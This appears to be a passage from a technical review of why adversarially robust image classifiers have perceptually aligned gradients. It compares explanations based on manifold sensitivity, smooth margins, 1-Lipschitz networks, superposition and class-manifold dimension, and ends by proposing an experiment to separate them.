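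All the methods showed the same pattern as regularisation increased. With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues call these three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The second is named after the Bayes classifier, which is the best possible classifier.

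Alignment, measured as similarity to a diffusion model's score, rose at first, peaked at moderate regularisation and declined when regularisation was excessive. It also declined on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels once training became excessive.

In a smaller experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea of a distractor by placing a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

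The experiments leave three gaps in the evidence about causation. First, the sensitivity tests used random noise rather than attacks. To first order, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length, so these tests provide little evidence about robust accuracy.

Second, equal sensitivity on and off the manifold is a weak requirement. The estimated manifold has 128 directions, and the other 2,944 lead away from it. If a network responds equally to noise of the same length in both sets of directions, its gradient is no closer to the manifold than a random vector. For half of its squared gradient to lie on the manifold, the network must respond almost five times as strongly to on-manifold noise as to off-manifold noise.

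The third gap is that, for the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they summed the gradients of all ten logits. This sum keeps only the part the logits share, which does not affect decisions. They found the same trend using the predicted class's logit and a class-conditional diffusion model, but a single logit's gradient also contains the shared part. The rise and fall of alignment might look different if they measured the gradients of differences between logits.

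### What the account predicts for gradient supervision

Because ρ is a ratio, it does not determine how far an attacker must move an image. Suppose a score has the gradient (1, 10), where only the first coordinate lies on the manifold, so that ρ is 0.99. If the first component grows to 100 and the score at the image stays the same, ρ falls to 0.01. The gradient now lies almost entirely on the manifold, but it is ten times as long, so the linearised distance to the boundary is a tenth of what it was.

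Writing that distance in terms of the on-manifold gradient separates the two effects:

$$\frac{|f|}{\|\nabla f\|}=\frac{|f|}{\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Supervising gradients should therefore help to the extent that it flattens the classifier off the manifold without making it steeper along the manifold. If the gradient starts out no better aligned with the manifold than a random direction, removing its off-manifold part would increase the distance at most about fivefold on CIFAR-10 with a 128-dimensional manifold. Any further gain requires a smaller on-manifold gradient relative to the score, which may reduce accuracy.

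Several earlier results fit this account. Real images vary smoothly, so random noise and sign flips between neighbouring pixels are mostly off-manifold. Pixel-permuted targets should therefore work badly, as they did for Noack and colleagues. The account also predicts the failure of the ImageNet variant whose saliency maps resembled the image but whose gradients flipped sign between neighbouring pixels. By contrast, the difference between two photographs lies largely in directions along which photographs vary. This would explain why one arbitrary picture per class gave Ganz and colleagues most of the L2 robustness that diffusion scores gave, even though the picture was a poor guide to its class.

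Under this account, a network can also be strongly robust, at least by benchmark standards, while its gradients are poorly aligned. The linearised distance showed that even a small cosine with a meaningful direction can put adversarial examples beyond the perturbation limit, and such a gradient could still look mostly like noise. The excessive regime is a less useful example, because a network that misclassifies many clean images cannot have high robust accuracy, even if its predictions are stable.

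A model can also have aligned gradients but little robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues found this after adversarial training with a small epsilon, which may already remove enough off-manifold sensitivity to make gradients recognisable. SBGC, the generative classifier that lost all its accuracy under attack, is harder to explain. It approximates the ideal classifier, whose gradients should lie on the manifold, so either its actual gradients do not lie there or its on-manifold gradients are too steep.

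These checks are indirect because none of the gradient-supervision experiments measured sensitivity on and off the manifold. The good fit is also unsurprising, since on-manifold targets are usually meaningful. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for targets that have only one of these properties.

### Smooth boundaries

An older proposal is that robust networks have smoother decision boundaries. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, alignment means agreement between the gradient at an image and the direction perpendicular to the nearest boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and x′ is the closest point on that boundary, then

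$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

where n is the gradient at x′. In a smooth network, the gradient at the image is therefore a good guide to the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the two gradients was 59.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.23 for one adversarially trained against L2 attacks. On ImageNet, the figures were 8.48 and 0.41. However, the measure does not correct for gradient length, so two short gradients have a small difference even if they point in different directions.

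Smoothness also cannot explain why the boundary itself should have a meaningful direction. The linear score x₁ + 10x₂ is smooth, and its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere, but the score is fragile and its gradient points mostly along an uninformative coordinate. The same problem appears in the ImageNet results, where 47% of the ordinary network's gradient weight fell inside the box around the object, both at the image and at the nearest boundary. In the robust network, both figures were 60%. If smoothness only made the gradient at the image match the direction of an already meaningful boundary more closely, the ordinary network's boundary gradient should have had more of its weight inside the box than its gradient at the image did.

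### Large margins with a limit on slope

Smoothness is a better candidate when combined with a large margin, meaning a large gap between the scores of the two classes. A network is *1-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. If such a network chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change its decision, so a larger |f(x)| guarantees robustness to larger perturbations.

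Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks to push the average scores of two classes as far apart as possible, with an extra penalty on images whose score falls short of a set margin. This objective comes from *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one distribution into another by the least total movement. They proved that at the optimum, the gradient at an image points along the line to the image of the other class with which the transport plan pairs it. If the classes are far enough apart for the chosen margin, the nearest adversarial example lies on the same line, at

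$$x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The earlier identity for a pair of images shows why one objective produces both aligned gradients and robustness. Once the gradient's length reaches its limit of 1, training can widen the gap in score only by aligning the gradient more closely with the line joining the images. A larger score also guarantees a larger minimum distance to the decision boundary. Training on this objective requires neither adversarial examples nor gradient targets.

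On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues measured alignment as the rank correlation between saliency maps and the image regions people marked as important. Their 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 outscored more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained to match human importance maps. The 1-Lipschitz network classified 67% of images correctly, compared with 75% for an ordinary version, and a network with twice as many parameters reached 70%.

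This is the clearest demonstration that alignment and robustness can arise together without either being a training target. But the proofs cover only two classes and assume a perfect optimum, and the ImageNet measure tests only where in an image a network is sensitive. Changing images along the gradients clearly turned them into another class on small datasets, but the results were less convincing on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, it may be hard to define a transport plan for each pair of classes.

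### Overlapping internal features

Another proposed cause is *superposition*. Researchers often describe a network's internal state as a sum of features, each with its own direction. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small when few features are active, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects on one target add up.

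Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when fewer are active at a time, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the data. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust networks they compared as in the robust ones.

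In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust training reduces superposition, because they had no way to change superposition and observe the effect on robustness. They fitted *sparse autoencoders*, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features, to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet at four levels of adversarial strength. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust training might also make the activity simpler, and so easier to rebuild, by discarding information.

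They did not measure gradient alignment. They suggest that without superposition, individual neurons can stand for single concepts and are less noisy, which would make robust networks easier to interpret. A linear model makes the connection to gradients explicit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks in which a matrix W_e compresses the input and each class k has a readout direction w_k. The most effective L2 perturbation for turning class j into class k is

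$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

This formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the features of different classes do not overlap, the gradient is nonzero only at inputs that are evidence for one of the two classes. If they do overlap, it is also nonzero at unrelated inputs. Interference therefore both degrades the gradient and creates adversarial examples. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula. When the hidden layer was wide enough to keep all classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the decision also altered the correct answer.

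The evidence for image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and compared an attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each class to have its own. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the ten-dimensional version, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

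They also treat perceptual alignment separately, as a property of the input gradients of adversarially trained models. That description is too narrow, because norm penalties also produce aligned gradients, and Kaur and colleagues showed that randomized smoothing does too. Measuring logit-difference gradients while varying the width of the final layer would show whether superposition affects alignment in image classifiers as it does in the linear model.

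### Classes that accept too many images

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) traces adversarial examples to the *perceptual manifold* of a class, which it defines as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. It samples this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reaches that level of confidence, which produces the images described earlier.

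Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimate the manifold's dimension from these samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variation in a set of images lies along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values in an image if the variation is spread evenly. For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, it was about 10. For the set of images that an ordinary network assigns to a class, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. On ImageNet, it was about 20 for the photographs and more than 130,000 for the network's set. A set that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any given image, which would explain why a small perturbation is enough to reach another class.

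Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions, but the most robust networks still had dimensions of around 250. Alignment in this study is the overlap between the directions that account for 90% of the variance in natural images and an equal number of leading directions in a network's samples. This overlap barely exceeds chance even in the most robust networks. The few recognisable samples came only from the classes with the lowest dimensions.

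The study proposes low dimension as a condition for both robustness and human-like classes. Its evidence is correlational, since none of the networks was trained to lower the dimension, and the sampling method may account for part of the correlation. The samples start as uniform noise, which varies evenly in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension is close to the maximum. Samples that need a larger change can differ more from noise and so can have a lower dimension. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far an image must move to enter a class, which is close to a measure of robustness.

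However, the study shows a limitation of supervising gradients only at training images. A network could match every target gradient at those images and still assign confident labels to vast numbers of noise images.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would vary the direction of the gradient while holding its norm, the network's curvature and clean accuracy fixed. The scores must be free to vary, because fixing them along with the norm would also fix the linearised distance to the boundary, and direction could then have no first-order effect. When the scores can vary, a better-aligned gradient can produce a larger score and so a more distant boundary.

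Networks like those of Serrurier and colleagues would suit this test, because their layers are built to keep the gradient's length close to 1. The training term should act on differences between logits, so that the network can't satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit. The test should also measure curvature both at each image and between the image and its adversarial version.

The choice of targets would then distinguish the explanations. *Phase scrambling* keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in a picture but shifts the waves at random, leaving smooth blotches with no recognisable object. The table shows the gain in robustness over a network with no target that each explanation predicts.

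| Target for a logit difference | Meaning matters | Off-manifold flatness matters | Smoothness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between diffusion scores for the two classes | large | large | large |
| Difference between phase-scrambled class pictures | little | some | large |
| Difference between two fixed pictures of static | little | little | large |
| New static for every image | little | little | little |

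The networks would also have to match their targets about equally well. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because a network has no rule to learn for random noise that changes with every image. The experiment should measure robustness with AutoAttack at several values of epsilon, since testing only a large epsilon could hide a modest gain.

No one appears to have published such an experiment. The permutation series by Noack and colleagues comes closest, but gradient length fell with alignment, the data were MNIST digits, and the evaluation predates AutoAttack. Srinivas and colleagues varied the strength of regularisation, which changes direction, length and curvature together. Ganz and colleagues compared several meaningful targets but no meaningless ones. Their code is public, so others could add a static target and measure gradient length, curvature and off-manifold sensitivity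 without developing a new method.
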